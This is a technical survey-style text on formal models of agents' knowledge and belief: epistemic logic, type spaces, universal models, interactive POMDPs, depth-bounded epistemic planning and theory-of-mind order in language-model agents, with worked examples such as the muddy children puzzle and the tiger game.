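The muddy children puzzle shows how agents update a finite structure. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) assume that the children are perceptive, intelligent and truthful and that they answer simultaneously. With three children, Alice, Bob and Carol, there are eight worlds. In world 110, Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. Each child sees only the other two foreheads, so it cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in its own digit.

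A public announcement removes every world in which it is false and leaves the relations among the remaining worlds unchanged. Suppose all three children are muddy.

| Announcement | Worlds removed | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 8 |
| Father: at least one of you is muddy | 000 | 7 |
| Everyone says "no" | 100, 010, 001 | 4 |
| Everyone says "no" again | 110, 101, 011 | 1 |

In world 100, Alice would consider 000 and 100 possible. Once the father has spoken, only 100 remains, so she would say "yes" in the first round. When everyone says "no", the children can rule out 100, and by the same reasoning 010 and 001. In world 110, Alice's only alternative was 010. With 010 ruled out, she and Bob would say "yes" in the second round, so a second round of "no" answers rules out 110. All three children say "yes" in the third round.

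Even before the father spoke, no child in world 111 considered 000 possible. World 000 is three steps away from 111. Alice considers 011 possible, in 011 Bob would consider 001 possible, and in 001 Carol would consider 000 possible. The announcement removes this third-order doubt, which changes the children's first-order knowledge after two rounds of answers.

Eight worlds are enough because the structure assumes that everyone's eyesight, honesty and reasoning are common knowledge. The level-by-level construction with three facts and three agents has 8 × 128³ = 16,777,216 worlds at level 1 alone, including worlds in which the children cannot see one another. If Bob might not be listening, his "no" does not rule out 010, and the model needs more worlds to represent that possibility.

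### Event models

Public announcements reach everyone, and everyone can see that they do. Dynamic epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies how information changes knowledge, represents other kinds of communication with event models, also called action models. An event model lists the events that might be taking place. Each event has a precondition that must be true for it to occur, and each agent has a relation that links the events it cannot tell apart.

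Updating a Kripke structure pairs each world with every event whose precondition holds in that world. An agent cannot tell two pairs apart if it cannot tell the two worlds apart and cannot tell the two events apart.

The three-world structure comes from pairing two initial worlds with the two events of an event model. The task is live in one world and cancelled in the other, and neither agent can tell the worlds apart. The event "B receives a confirmation" has the precondition that the task is live, while "B receives nothing" can always occur. B can tell the events apart, but A cannot. A cancelled task never produces a confirmation, so three of the four pairs remain. These are w₁, w₂ and w₃, with the relations in the earlier table.

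If the father secretly whispers to Alice, the other children believe nothing has happened. Their relation then leads from the whisper to "nothing happens" but not back, so the resulting structure represents belief that may be false. According to *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (2023), fuller versions of the logic can handle events such as private communication, interception, spying and changes to the facts.

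Representing this variety can require a large model, because each update with an event model of m events can multiply the number of worlds by m. Ten updates with two events each can turn two worlds into 2,048, although preconditions and contraction often keep the number lower.

### Symbolic encodings

A Kripke structure for n muddy children has 2ⁿ worlds, so a program that lists them soon runs out of memory as n grows. Johan van Benthem, Jan van Eijck, Malvin Gattinger and Kaile Su developed a more compact encoding for model checking, which means automatically testing whether a formula is true in a model. They also call the encoded object a knowledge structure, which is confusing because it has no levels. "Symbolic structure" is a clearer name.

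A symbolic structure consists of a list of Boolean variables, a formula θ called the state law, and, for each agent, the set of variables it observes. The worlds are the truth assignments that satisfy θ. An agent cannot distinguish two worlds if the worlds agree on all the variables it observes. In an example from *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles*, the variables are p and q, the law is "if p then q", agent 1 observes p, and agent 2 observes q. Three of the four assignments satisfy the law. When p is true, agent 1 knows that q is true without observing it.

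The lossy confirmation has an equally short description. The variables are "live" and "received", the law is "if received then live", B observes "received", and A observes nothing. "Received" is needed because "live" alone does not distinguish w₁ from w₂. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) describes transformers, the symbolic counterpart of event models. Here, the transformer adds "received" and its law to a structure that contained only "live".

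In the muddy children puzzle, let a, b and c mean that Alice, Bob and Carol are muddy. Alice observes b and c. The law is always true at first, and the father's announcement changes it to "a or b or c".

Testing what Alice knows requires only Boolean operations. She knows that she is muddy if "θ implies a" is true for both values of a, the one variable she cannot observe. The implication always holds when a is true, and it holds when a is false only if b and c are also false. So "Alice knows that she is muddy" reduces to "Bob and Carol are clean". When all three children say "no", the program adds to θ the negation of this condition and the corresponding negations for Bob and Carol. The new law is that at least two children are muddy.

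Programs often store such laws as binary decision diagrams, graphs that test one variable at a time and merge identical parts of different branches. With 100 children and 49 rounds of "no", the law is that at least 50 are muddy. About 7 × 10²⁹ worlds satisfy it, but its diagram has only 50 × 51 = 2,550 decision nodes, because branches with the same numbers of muddy and clean children so far share a node. *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* uses a variant, the zero-suppressed decision diagram, which leaves out variables that must be false. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* computes common knowledge symbolically, from formulas, without listing the worlds.

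Not every model compresses this well. With n variables there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of worlds, too many for each to have a short description. The muddy children's laws are simple because the children are interchangeable, and agents with irregular access to information may not have laws as simple.

The worst-case running time does not improve either. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* reports that, on an explicit Kripke model, formulas about knowledge and public announcements can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the model. Adding event models makes the problem PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and all known methods can take exponential time. On symbolic structures, the problem is PSPACE-complete in all three cases, even for formulas about knowledge alone. Part of the reason is that running time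 is measured relative to the size of the input. An explicit model lists every world, so visiting them all takes little time relative to the model's size. A symbolic structure lists only the variables and the law, and a program may still have to examine exponentially many worlds.

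## Comparing type spaces with knowledge structures

Type spaces and possible-worlds models each omit information that the other contains, and in the joint-action game that information can change an agent's best choice.

Suppose agent A knows that the task is live but does not know whether B knows it. Three worlds are enough to represent this:

| World | Task | B | A considers possible | B considers possible |
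|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Live | Informed | v₁, v₂ | v₁ |
| v₂ | Live | Uninformed | v₁, v₂ | v₂, v₃ |
| v₃ | Cancelled | Uninformed | v₃ | v₂, v₃ |

Assume that an informed B acts and an uninformed B waits. If A assigns probability p to B being informed, acting is worth an expected 3p − 2 points to A. At p = 0.9 this is 0.7, so A should act. At p = 0.5 it is −0.5, so A should wait. As in the lost-confirmation example, the table of worlds is the same in both cases. A designer who has only the table could follow a worst-case rule, under which A always waits because acting might lose 2 points, but then A would wait even at p = 0.999.

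The assumption about B also depends on the missing number. At p = 0.9, an informed B that knows A's odds expects A to act, so it acts too. At p = 0.5, it expects A to wait, so it waits too, even though it knows the task is live.

Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, put both kinds of model into one format. They write an agent's knowledge as a function that gives 1 to every event the agent knows and 0 to every other event. In the example, "B is informed" and "B is uninformed" both get 0. A probabilistic model has a separate operator for each p, meaning "the agent assigns this event probability at least p". With only the values 0 and 1, these operators are all the same, so the knowledge model has no equivalent of the 2/3 threshold on which A's choice depends.

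Type spaces have the opposite gap, because they represent the probabilities an agent assigns but not what it knows. One version of A might read the task's status under a lock that stops anyone from changing it, while another reads a cached copy and ignores the chance that it is out of date. Both assign probability 1 to "live", compute the same expected payoffs and make the same choice, but only the version with the cached copy can act on a cancelled task and lose 2 points.

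*From Type Spaces to Probability Frames and Back, via Language* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2017) translates type spaces into possible-worlds models with probabilities. The translation creates a world for every combination of a state and a type for each agent. One of these worlds therefore combines a cancelled task with a type for which A is certain the task is live. To guarantee that A is never wrong in this way, the modeller would have to delete that world, but the definition of a type space provides no way to record the deletion.

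### When a countable hierarchy is enough

A belief hierarchy has one level for each whole number. Fagin, Geanakoplos and colleagues studied when these countably many levels completely describe the agents' uncertainty in *The Expressive Power of the Hierarchical Approach to Modeling Knowledge and Common Knowledge* (1992) and its journal version, *The hierarchical approach to modeling knowledge and common knowledge* (1999). The journal version gives several necessary and sufficient conditions. The probabilistic approach meets one of them, but in general, whether a countable hierarchy suffices can depend on how "rich" the underlying states are.

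Heifetz and Samet trace the difference between probability and knowledge to continuity. For example, suppose agents B and C confirm a live task to each other over an unreliable link. Each confirmation that arrives adds an order to their nested knowledge, and the exchange stops when one is lost. A third agent, A, cannot see how many confirmations arrived. One version of A is sure that nothing else happened, so it knows that B and C lack common knowledge. Another version also considers it possible that B and C heard a public broadcast, which would have given them common knowledge.

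At each finite level of a knowledge structure, A's set describes B's and C's knowledge only up to some finite depth. Up to that depth, a world with a broadcast is the same as a world in which enough confirmations arrived. The two versions of A therefore have the same set at every finite level, even though only one has ruled out common knowledge. Distinguishing them requires another level after all the finite ones.

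When beliefs are probabilities, the finite levels determine the probability A assigns to B and C having common knowledge. Let qₖ be the probability A assigns to B and C having nested knowledge up to at least order k. By countable additivity, the probability A assigns to common knowledge is the limit of qₖ as k grows. If qₖ = 0.5ᵏ, this limit is 0. If qₖ = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5ᵏ, it is 0.3.

Knowledge has no such rule. The version of A that has ruled out the broadcast knows that the nesting stops at some order, but it does not know, for any particular k, that the nesting stops by order k. If the designer added "there was a broadcast" to the basic facts, the two versions would differ at level 1, so the richness of the states can matter.

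### Knowledge spaces of arbitrarily high rank

One extra level would be enough for the broadcast example, but Heifetz and Samet proved that no fixed number is enough for every model. They study knowledge spaces, their name for Kripke structures that represent knowledge. Bisimulation contraction groups the worlds of a space by their facts in round 0, then splits the groups in later rounds by what the agents know. The rank of the space is the number of later rounds in which a group splits. In the three-world table, round 0 separates v₃ from the other two worlds. Round 1 separates v₁ from v₂, because in v₁, but not in v₂, B knows that the task is live. All three worlds are then separate, so the rank is 1.

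In an infinite space, the rounds can continue past every whole number. Mathematicians number them with ordinals, which continue after 0, 1, 2, … with ω, ω+1, and so on. For every ordinal, Heifetz and Samet construct a space of that rank with only two players and a coin toss.

Each player has a record with one letter per round, S for sober or D for drunk. A player who is sober at round 0 knows how the coin landed. At each later finite round n, being sober means knowing whether the other player was sober at round n − 1. From some finite round on, each player is drunk at every round before round ω.

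Round ω has no immediate predecessor, so sobriety there needs a different meaning. A player who is sober at round ω knows whether the other's final run of D's began at an even or an odd round. The finite rounds never reveal this, because once a player's own run of D's has begun, that player cannot rule out that the other's began later, at a round that might be even or odd. Sobriety at round ω therefore provides new information, and at round ω+1 each player may or may not know whether the other has it. The same construction works at every later ordinal without an immediate predecessor.

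The construction would fail with countably additive probabilities, because the finite orders of belief would fix the probability that the other player gave in at each odd round, and these probabilities would add up to the probability of "odd".

No universal knowledge space exists if there are at least two agents and two states of nature. A map that preserves facts and knowledge can lead only to a space of equal or higher rank. The number of worlds in a space limits its rank, so for any proposed universal space there is another of higher rank that does not map into it. *Hierarchies of knowledge* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) constructs a canonical space for each ordinal, by analogy with Mertens and Zamir's probabilistic construction, but the sequence of spaces never ends because there is no last ordinal.

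A designer can still compute everything the agents know in a finite Kripke structure, but the theorem rules out moving to a largest model that makes no unnecessary assumptions. In the three-world table, for example, it is common knowledge that A knows the task's status. The designer can drop that assumption by adding worlds in which A does not know the status, but the enlarged structure will contain assumptions of its own.

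### Universality relative to a language

Roy and Pacuit, in *Of what one cannot speak, must one pass over in silence*, reply that the impossibility depends on a very demanding definition of universality. The maps in Heifetz and Samet's theorem must preserve knowledge of every set of worlds, including sets that no sentence describes. Roy and Pacuit instead fix a language of finite sentences about facts, individual knowledge and common knowledge, and require a map to preserve only which sentences are true. They argue that the canonical model, a standard construction in modal logic, is then universal. Its worlds are the maximal consistent sets of sentences, and a world in any other structure maps to the set of sentences true there.

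Their argument needs a small repair because the language includes common knowledge. Consider the infinite list "everyone knows the task is live", "everyone knows that everyone knows it", and so on, together with "it is not common knowledge that the task is live". Any finite part of this list can be true, so no finite proof refutes the list, and it counts as consistent. But the whole list cannot be true at any world.

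Bjorndahl and Halpern face the same problem with probabilities. An agent cannot assign "live" a probability that is at least θ for every θ below 1/2 but is itself below 1/2, although any finite number of these conditions can hold together. They avoid the problem by using only sets whose sentences are all true together at some world of some model. The same change fixes Roy and Pacuit's construction, and every knowledge space still maps into the corrected version.

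The language determines which differences the universal model preserves. If the language has only individual knowledge, the two versions of A in the broadcast example satisfy the same sentences. If it also has common knowledge, they differ on the sentence "A knows that B and C do not have common knowledge that the task is live." Roy and Pacuit accept that other structures may involve weaker assumptions than the canonical model in ways the language cannot express. They leave open how detailed a description an analyst needs.

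In *Mathematical Foundations for Joining Only Knowing and Common Knowledge (Extended Version)*, Cramer, Pollaci and Bogaerts (2023) study a richer language that includes "only knowing", where an agent knows a statement and what follows from it, but nothing else. Only knowing is difficult to represent level by level because a deeper description might always reveal more knowledge. They therefore record both the lower-level worlds that an agent considers possible and those it considers impossible. A world belongs to both sets if the agent considers some of its deeper versions possible and others impossible. They prove that levels up to ω² + 1 are enough to evaluate every sentence, where ω² comes after infinitely many infinite runs of levels. The worlds that are complete at that depth form a single canonical structure.

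Translating a probabilistic model into a type space also depends on a language. To turn a possible-worlds model with probabilities into a type space, a modeller must split each world into a state and a type for each agent, but the model doesn't mark which features are basic facts. Bjorndahl and Halpern add a language with lists of basic facts and probability thresholds, and their translation merges worlds that satisfy the same sentences. If the only threshold is 1, the versions of A that assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to their partner being informed become the same type. Adding a threshold of 2/3 separates them. With a suitably expressive language, translating the canonical model produces the universal type space.

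A universal space may not exist even when beliefs are probabilities. *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces* (Meier, 2006) drops countable additivity and requires only that the probabilities of finitely many exclusive events add up. A universal space still exists if the modeller suitably restricts which sets count as events. If every set counts, a probabilistic version of the sober-and-drunk example shows that none exists.

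### Combining knowledge and probability

In 2008 Martin Meier defined knowledge-belief spaces, which represent both agents' probabilities and their knowledge. *On the completeness of the universal knowledge–belief space* (Pintér, 2011) restates the definition. At each world, an agent has a probability distribution over worlds and a set of events that it knows. An agent that knows an event must assign it probability 1. It must also know any event that holds at every world where its probabilities are the same as at the current world.

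This format can represent an agent that knows the task is live and assigns probability 0.9 to its partner being informed, or one that is certain the task is live without knowing it. However, the definition makes agents aware of what they do not know. If A assigns probability 1 to "live" without knowing that the task is live, A must be certain that it does not know this. The format therefore cannot represent an agent that reads a stale copy and wrongly thinks it has verified the task's status. Modelling that mistake requires a notion of belief that allows an agent to be wrong about what it knows.

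Meier proved that a universal knowledge-belief space exists. In his definition, knowledge applies only to measurable events. A map into the universal space has to preserve knowledge only of that space's measurable events. These events have a role similar to that of the language in Roy and Pacuit's argument.

Pintér shows that the universal space is nevertheless incomplete, because some probability distributions over the facts and the other agents' knowledge and beliefs do not belong to any type. Suppose A assigned probability 1/2 to "B knows that A knows the task is live" and 1/2 to "B knows that A knows the task is cancelled". If A knows that the task is live, it must assign 0 to the second statement. If A does not know that the task is live, it must assign 0 to the first. No type can therefore have this distribution. Pintér takes no position on whether the fault lies in the model or in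 the demand for completeness. Excluding these beliefs seems harmless because they contradict what A knows about itself, but a designer cannot choose an arbitrary distribution and assume that some type has it.

### Updating and choosing a format

New evidence often changes probabilities without ruling anything out. Suppose A initially assigns probability p = 0.5 to B being informed, then receives an acknowledgement, which arrives with probability 0.8 if B is informed and 0.2 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, p rises to 0.8. Acting is then worth 0.4, so A should now act, still assuming that an informed B acts. In a possible-worlds model, A still considers both an informed and an uninformed B possible.

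Bayes' rule is undefined when an agent learns something to which it assigned probability 0, because the formula divides by zero. A conditional probability system avoids this by storing in advance what the agent would believe after each of a list of events, including events of probability 0. *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems* (2017) constructs a universal type structure for such beliefs. In a possible-worlds model of knowledge, a true public announcement never causes this problem, because it never removes the actual world.

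| | Type space | Possible-worlds model | Knowledge-belief space |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A probability distribution for each type | The worlds each agent has not ruled out | Probabilities and known events |
| What it loses | Whether a certain belief is guaranteed true | How likely each world is | Agents that wrongly think they know something |
| Size for two agents | 2nm² probabilities, with n states and m types per agent | 2N group labels, with N worlds | Up to 2N² probabilities, plus the known events |
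| Updating | Bayes' rule, which fails after an event of probability 0 | Simple deletion for public announcements, but no way to weigh evidence | Must update probabilities and knowledge consistently |
| Universal model | Exists for countably additive beliefs | None in general, but one exists for a fixed finitary language | Exists, but is incomplete |
| Questions it can answer | Which action has the highest expected payoff? Which strategies form an equilibrium? | What does each agent know? What is common knowledge? | Is an action worth taking, and does the agent know that the task is live? |

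## Stopping the recursion at a fixed depth

Type spaces and Kripke structures cover every order of belief by referring back to themselves. A more direct method is truncation, in which the designer keeps an agent's beliefs up to a fixed order and replaces all higher orders with an assumption. Calculations start from that assumption and work through finitely many levels.

The assumption about level-0 agents can determine the result no matter how many levels the designer adds. In the joint-action game, suppose A and B are both certain that the task is live, and the designer assumes that a level-0 agent acts with probability 0.5. A level-1 agent expects a level-0 partner, and 0.5 is below the threshold of 2/3, so it waits. A level-2 agent expects a level-1 partner, so it waits too, and so does every agent at a higher level. If the designer had assumed a probability of 0.7, every agent from level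 1 up would act.

### Interactive POMDPs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It specifies the states of the environment, the agent's actions and their effects, what the agent observes, and its rewards. The agent can't observe the state directly, so it keeps a probability distribution over states and updates it by Bayes' rule.

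An ordinary POMDP can represent another agent only as noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which first appeared in 2005, add a model of the other agent to the state. The model may be a simple rule for choosing actions, or it may be a type, with beliefs, preferences and rational choice. Beliefs about types can nest without end, in which case a computer can only approximate the best action. They therefore build a finitely nested version from the bottom up:

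- A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state. It treats the other agent's actions as noise.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and the other agent's level-0 model.
- A level-l agent has beliefs about the physical state and the other agent's model, which can be of any level up to l − 1.

A level-0 agent has first-order beliefs, so a level-l agent has beliefs up to order l + 1.

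One example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. An agent that listens hears the growl from the correct side with probability 0.85. With one move left, an agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, because at 90% the expected score from opening the other door is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening.

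In the two-agent version, the tiger's position is reset at random after either agent opens a door, so A needs to predict whether B will open one. The level-0 treatment assumes B opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8. These probabilities come from treating all of B's possible beliefs about the tiger's position as equally likely. A tenth of those beliefs are extreme enough to justify opening the left door, and another tenth justify opening the right.

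A level-1 agent instead tracks B's belief. Write b(s, m) for the probability A assigns to physical state s and model m of B. After both agents act and A observes something, the new probability of (s′, m′) is proportional to the sum, over all s, m and actions of B, of

b(s, m) × Pr(B's action given m) × Pr(s′ given s and both actions) × Pr(A's observation given s′ and both actions) × Pr(m becomes m′).

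A has to solve B's planning problem to find B's action. To find how m changes, A updates B's belief for each observation B might make.

Suppose neither agent has any information about the tiger, and A knows that B has none. A works out that B will listen and then assign a probability of either 0.85 or 0.15 to the tiger being on the left. A also listens, and hears a growl on the left and no creaking door.

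| Tiger | B's probability of "left" | A's belief before its own observation | A's belief after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

A now assigns 0.85 to the tiger being on the left and 0.745 to B leaning the same way.

Tracking B's belief has no benefit when only one move remains. With three moves left, an agent that tracks it earns a higher expected reward than one that uses the noise model. In one case, a level-1 agent predicts at the second step that B will listen with probability 0.966, while the noise model still gives 0.8. A level-1 agent that hears a creak can also infer that B has probably opened a door, that earlier growls no longer indicate where the tiger is, and that B will not open a door in the next two steps.

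Computation grows quickly with depth because A must solve B's problem for every model of B it considers, and each of those models may require solving A's problem at a lower level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that with M models at each level, a level-l agent must solve on the order of Mˡ POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard over a finite number of steps and undecidable over an infinite number. Even with the extra levels, A may fail to predict the strategy of a partner that reasons more deeply than A allows for.

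### Approximating the nested models

A particle filter approximates a probability distribution with a sample of possible states, called particles. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) extends the method to nested beliefs. Each particle contains a physical state and a model of the other agent, whose belief is another set of particles. The algorithm samples the other agent's action and observation, then repeats the process one level down.

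Sampling makes each belief smaller, but the total number of particles still grows exponentially with the level of nesting. With 100 particles per belief, two nested levels need 10,000 particles and three need a million. The error bounds cover only one level of nesting. The number of possible future beliefs also grows with each step of planning. Considering only a sample of likely observations slows this growth substantially but does not stop it. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz tested their methods on standard small problems and on a larger one involving reconnaissance by an uncrewed aircraft.

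*Online Planning for Interactive-POMDPs using Nested Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Schwartz, Zhou and Kurniawati, 2022) evaluates actions by simulating many possible continuations. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) aims at larger problems and longer planning horizons, using a belief over a set of possible partner behaviours. A behaviour is a rule for choosing actions, so the planner doesn't have to work out which nested beliefs produced it, but it does depend on the set containing a behaviour close to the partner's own.

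### Cutting a Kripke structure at depth b

Truncation also works without probabilities. In epistemic planning, a planner starts with a Kripke structure, a list of possible actions and a goal such as "B knows that A knows the task is live", and searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. If the actions can be any event models, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists.

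*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) limits the planner to formulas with at most b nested "knows" operators. After each action, the planner replaces the structure with the smallest one that satisfies the same formulas up to depth b.

One way to find this smaller structure is to stop bisimulation contraction after b rounds, which merges worlds that agree up to depth b. *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (Bolander and Burigana, 2024) shows that the result can still be larger than necessary. An example is a chain of b + 1 worlds with the same facts, where the agent at each world considers only the next one possible, and at the last world considers none possible. No two of these worlds agree up to depth b, so none merge. But a single world with the same facts, where the agent considers only that world possible, agrees with the first world of the chain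 on every formula up to depth b.

Bolander and colleagues' improved contraction accounts for each world's distance from the actual one. A formula of depth b uses up d layers to reach a world d steps away, so only b − d layers remain to be evaluated there. That world therefore needs to match its replacement only up to depth b − d. They also make the result canonical, so two structures that agree up to depth b always contract to the same structure. The planner can then check whether it has already explored a situation with a simple comparison of contracted structures.

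The planner needs enough depth for the actions as well as the goal. If two structures agree up to depth b, and an action's conditions have depth d, the resulting structures are guaranteed to agree only up to depth b − d. A plan with actions of depths d₁, …, dₙ and a goal of depth g is therefore certain to have the same outcome in the truncated structure as in the full one if b is at least d₁ + … + dₙ + g.

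A number puzzle used by Bolander and colleagues can illustrate this. Anne and Bob receive consecutive numbers between 0 and 5, and each sees only their own. Anne has 3 and Bob has 4. Suppose a planner who can see both numbers wants Anne to learn Bob's through two public announcements, first "Anne does not know Bob's number" and then "Bob knows Anne's number". The two announcements and the goal each have depth 1, so depth 3 is sufficient. The table compares the full structure with a smaller one that keeps only the worlds within two steps of the actual world and is accurate up to depth 2. Anne's number comes first in each pair.

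| | Full structure | Structure cut at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (5,4), (3,4), (3,2), (1,2), (1,0) | (5,4), (3,4), (3,2), (1,2) |
| After the announcement about Anne | (3,4), (3,2), (1,2), (1,0) | (3,4), (3,2) |
| After the announcement about Bob | (3,4), (1,0) | (3,4), (3,2) |
| Does Anne know Bob's number? | Yes | No |

The cut removes (1,0), so Anne appears to know Bob's number in (1,2). The first announcement then wrongly eliminates (1,2). Without (1,2), Bob appears to know Anne's number in (3,2), so the second announcement fails to eliminate that world. The truncated structure was initially accurate up to depth 2, but after the announcements it gives the wrong answer to a question of depth 1.

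Bolander and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound, so any plan it returns achieves the goal. It also finds a plan whenever one exists within its depth bound. A planner that keeps raising the bound will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may search forever if there is none. For a bound of b, the worst-case running time is a tower of b + 1 exponentials, which matches the growth of the level-by-level knowledge structures described earlier. The problem is much more manageable when the numbers of agents and basic facts are small and fixed.

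### Agents that see others coarsely

An agent in a finitely nested interactive POMDP always models its partner at a lower level than its own. Willemien Kets developed type spaces without this requirement. In *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2021), an agent with a finite depth of reasoning assigns probabilities only to groups of the partner's types, and the types in a group differ only in their higher-order beliefs. This grouping allows two agents to have the same depth.

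The following table, adapted from her example, describes A's four types. B's are the same with the letters exchanged.

| A's type | Certain that the task is | Certain that B's type is |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | Live | b₁ or b₂ |
| a₂ | Live | b₃ or b₄ |
| a₃ | Cancelled | b₁ or b₂ |
| a₄ | Cancelled | b₃ or b₄ |

Types b₁ and b₂ are both certain that the task is live, so a₁ is certain that B thinks it is live. But b₁ thinks that A believes the task is live, while b₂ thinks that A believes it is cancelled. Type a₁ doesn't assign separate probabilities to b₁ and b₂, so it has no third-order belief about the task. In a Harsanyi type space, A would assign a probability to each, and the hierarchy would continue without end.

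Kets proves that every belief hierarchy of finite or infinite depth corresponds to a type in some space of this kind. Harsanyi types have a universal type space, but no single space of this kind contains all the others.

### Common belief without deep reasoning

Agents of limited depth can still have common belief, the counterpart of common knowledge for beliefs that may be false. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2012), an earlier version of the work, gives an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, have eye contact and are thinking about the value of a good. Each person has four types that believe the two have eye contact and one that believes they don't. Ann can distinguish Bob's first four types from the fifth, but not all of the first four from one another.

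All four of Ann's types that believe there is eye contact are also certain that Bob is one of his four types that believe it, and vice versa. The statements "both believe there is eye contact", "both believe that both believe it", and so on therefore describe the same set of types. Since Ann and Bob can reason about that set, they have beliefs about every statement in the infinite list. By contrast, Ann has no belief about the statement "Bob believes that Ann believes the value of the good is high", because it is true of only one of two types that she can't tell apart.

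A public announcement can work the same way as eye contact. If A and B both hear a broadcast that a task is live, and each can tell that the other heard it, even shallow agents can have common belief that it is live. If they confirmed it privately instead, each additional order of belief would be a new statement, and the agents would soon reach their depth limit.

Common belief differs slightly between these agents and Harsanyi types. Kets describes a case in which an announcement produces common belief in a fact, but no agent can assess the statement "both believe that both believe the fact" on its own. Even without an announcement, that statement might be true for some types, but the agents can't distinguish those types from others for which it is false. They can reason about the nested beliefs only as a consequence of the announcement.

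### When Harsanyi types predict too many equilibria

Truncation can make joint action easier by leaving out doubts. *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) studies a game with the same payoffs as the joint-action game. Each agent has two types, which assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to "live", and neither agent can distinguish the other's types. All four types acting is an equilibrium, since even the less confident type expects a payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. But a Harsanyi type space can contain types that have the same first-order beliefs and yet wait in every equilibrium, because their higher-order beliefs form a chain leading to a type that is certain the task is cancelled. The electronic mail game, which the next section explains, uses a similar chain.

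A designer might therefore choose a Harsanyi type space whose types have the same beliefs up to order k as the depth-k agents, and where this match is common belief. Kets proves that, in every game, every equilibrium of the depth-k agents is then also an equilibrium of the Harsanyi types. But for any depth-k type space and any Harsanyi type space, there is a game in which the Harsanyi types have an equilibrium with no counterpart for the depth-k agents.

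One of her examples uses agents of depth 2 and four possible states. In the first state, action 1 is always at least as good as any other action, and in the second, action 2 is. In the third state, the agents want to choose the same action out of these two, and in the fourth they want to choose different ones. If both agents choose a third action, each earns 1 point, whatever the state.

All types choosing action 3 is an equilibrium for both kinds of agent. Now suppose that types certain of the first state choose action 1 and types certain of the second choose action 2. B has two types that are certain of the third state. One expects to meet a type that chooses action 1, so it chooses action 1. The other expects to meet a type that chooses action 2, so it chooses action 2. Consider a type of A that is certain of the fourth state and certain that B is one of these two types. It wants to avoid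 B's action, but its beliefs don't specify how likely each type is, so its expected payoff is undefined and it has no best reply. The corresponding Harsanyi type is certain which of the two it faces, so it chooses whichever of actions 1 and 2 that type does not choose. The Harsanyi agents therefore have another equilibrium, which the depth-2 agents cannot have. Without action 3, the depth-2 agents would have no equilibrium.

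The same difficulty can arise for any finite depth. An agent has depth 2 only if its partner has at least two types with the same first-order belief but different second-order beliefs. Otherwise, knowing the partner's first-order belief would reveal its second-order belief, and the agent would have a depth of at least 3. The two types will act differently in some game. In other games, such as those where every type has a dominant action, the predictions can be identical.

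Replacing equilibrium with a weaker solution concept doesn't remove the problem, because interim correlated rationalizability has it too. A designer who wants to keep a Harsanyi type space can instead discard every equilibrium in which behaviour depends on beliefs of too high an order. Kets shows that this gives the right predictions if the type space is chosen appropriately.

### Theory-of-mind order in language-model agents

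*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form of truncation for language-model agents. An agent of theory-of-mind order 0 treats its partner as part of the environment. An agent of any higher order k assumes that its partner has order k − 1, predicts the partner's action and chooses the best reply. The experiments stop at order 2, partly because people rarely seem to reason more deeply than that.

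The simplest test is a repeated game with two options. Each agent earns 5 points in a round if they choose different options, and 0 if they choose the same one. They play 15 rounds without communicating, so the maximum is 75. Every episode starts after a failure to coordinate, because agents that coordinate once usually continue to do so. Agents with one-round memory see only their partner's last choice, while those with longer memory see how often their partner has chosen each option. All agents run on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and each result is an average over 30 runs.

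Mu and colleagues also tested two navigation games, in which the agents must reach their targets without blocking each other, and the cooking game Overcooked, in which they prepare and deliver soup. All three games are scored by the number of steps taken, so lower is better. Failed runs count as 30 steps in the navigation games and 100 in Overcooked.

| | One order apart | Equal orders, or orders 0 and 2 |
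|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, one-round memory | 75 points | 0 points |
| Matrix game, longer memory | 75 points | 0 to 22 points |
| First navigation game | 5.9 to 6.1 steps | 23.4 to 30 steps |
| Second navigation game | 7.1 to 8.1 steps | 29.9 to 30 steps |
| Overcooked | 43.8 to 51 steps | 83.5 to 100 steps |

Two agents choosing at random in the matrix game would coordinate in half the rounds and average 37.5 points. Agents with mismatched orders do worse than this because their reasoning makes them repeat the same mistake. Suppose both chose option A in the last round:

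- An agent of order 0 responds to its partner's last choice by switching to B.
- An agent of order 1 expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A.
- An agent of order 2 expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B.

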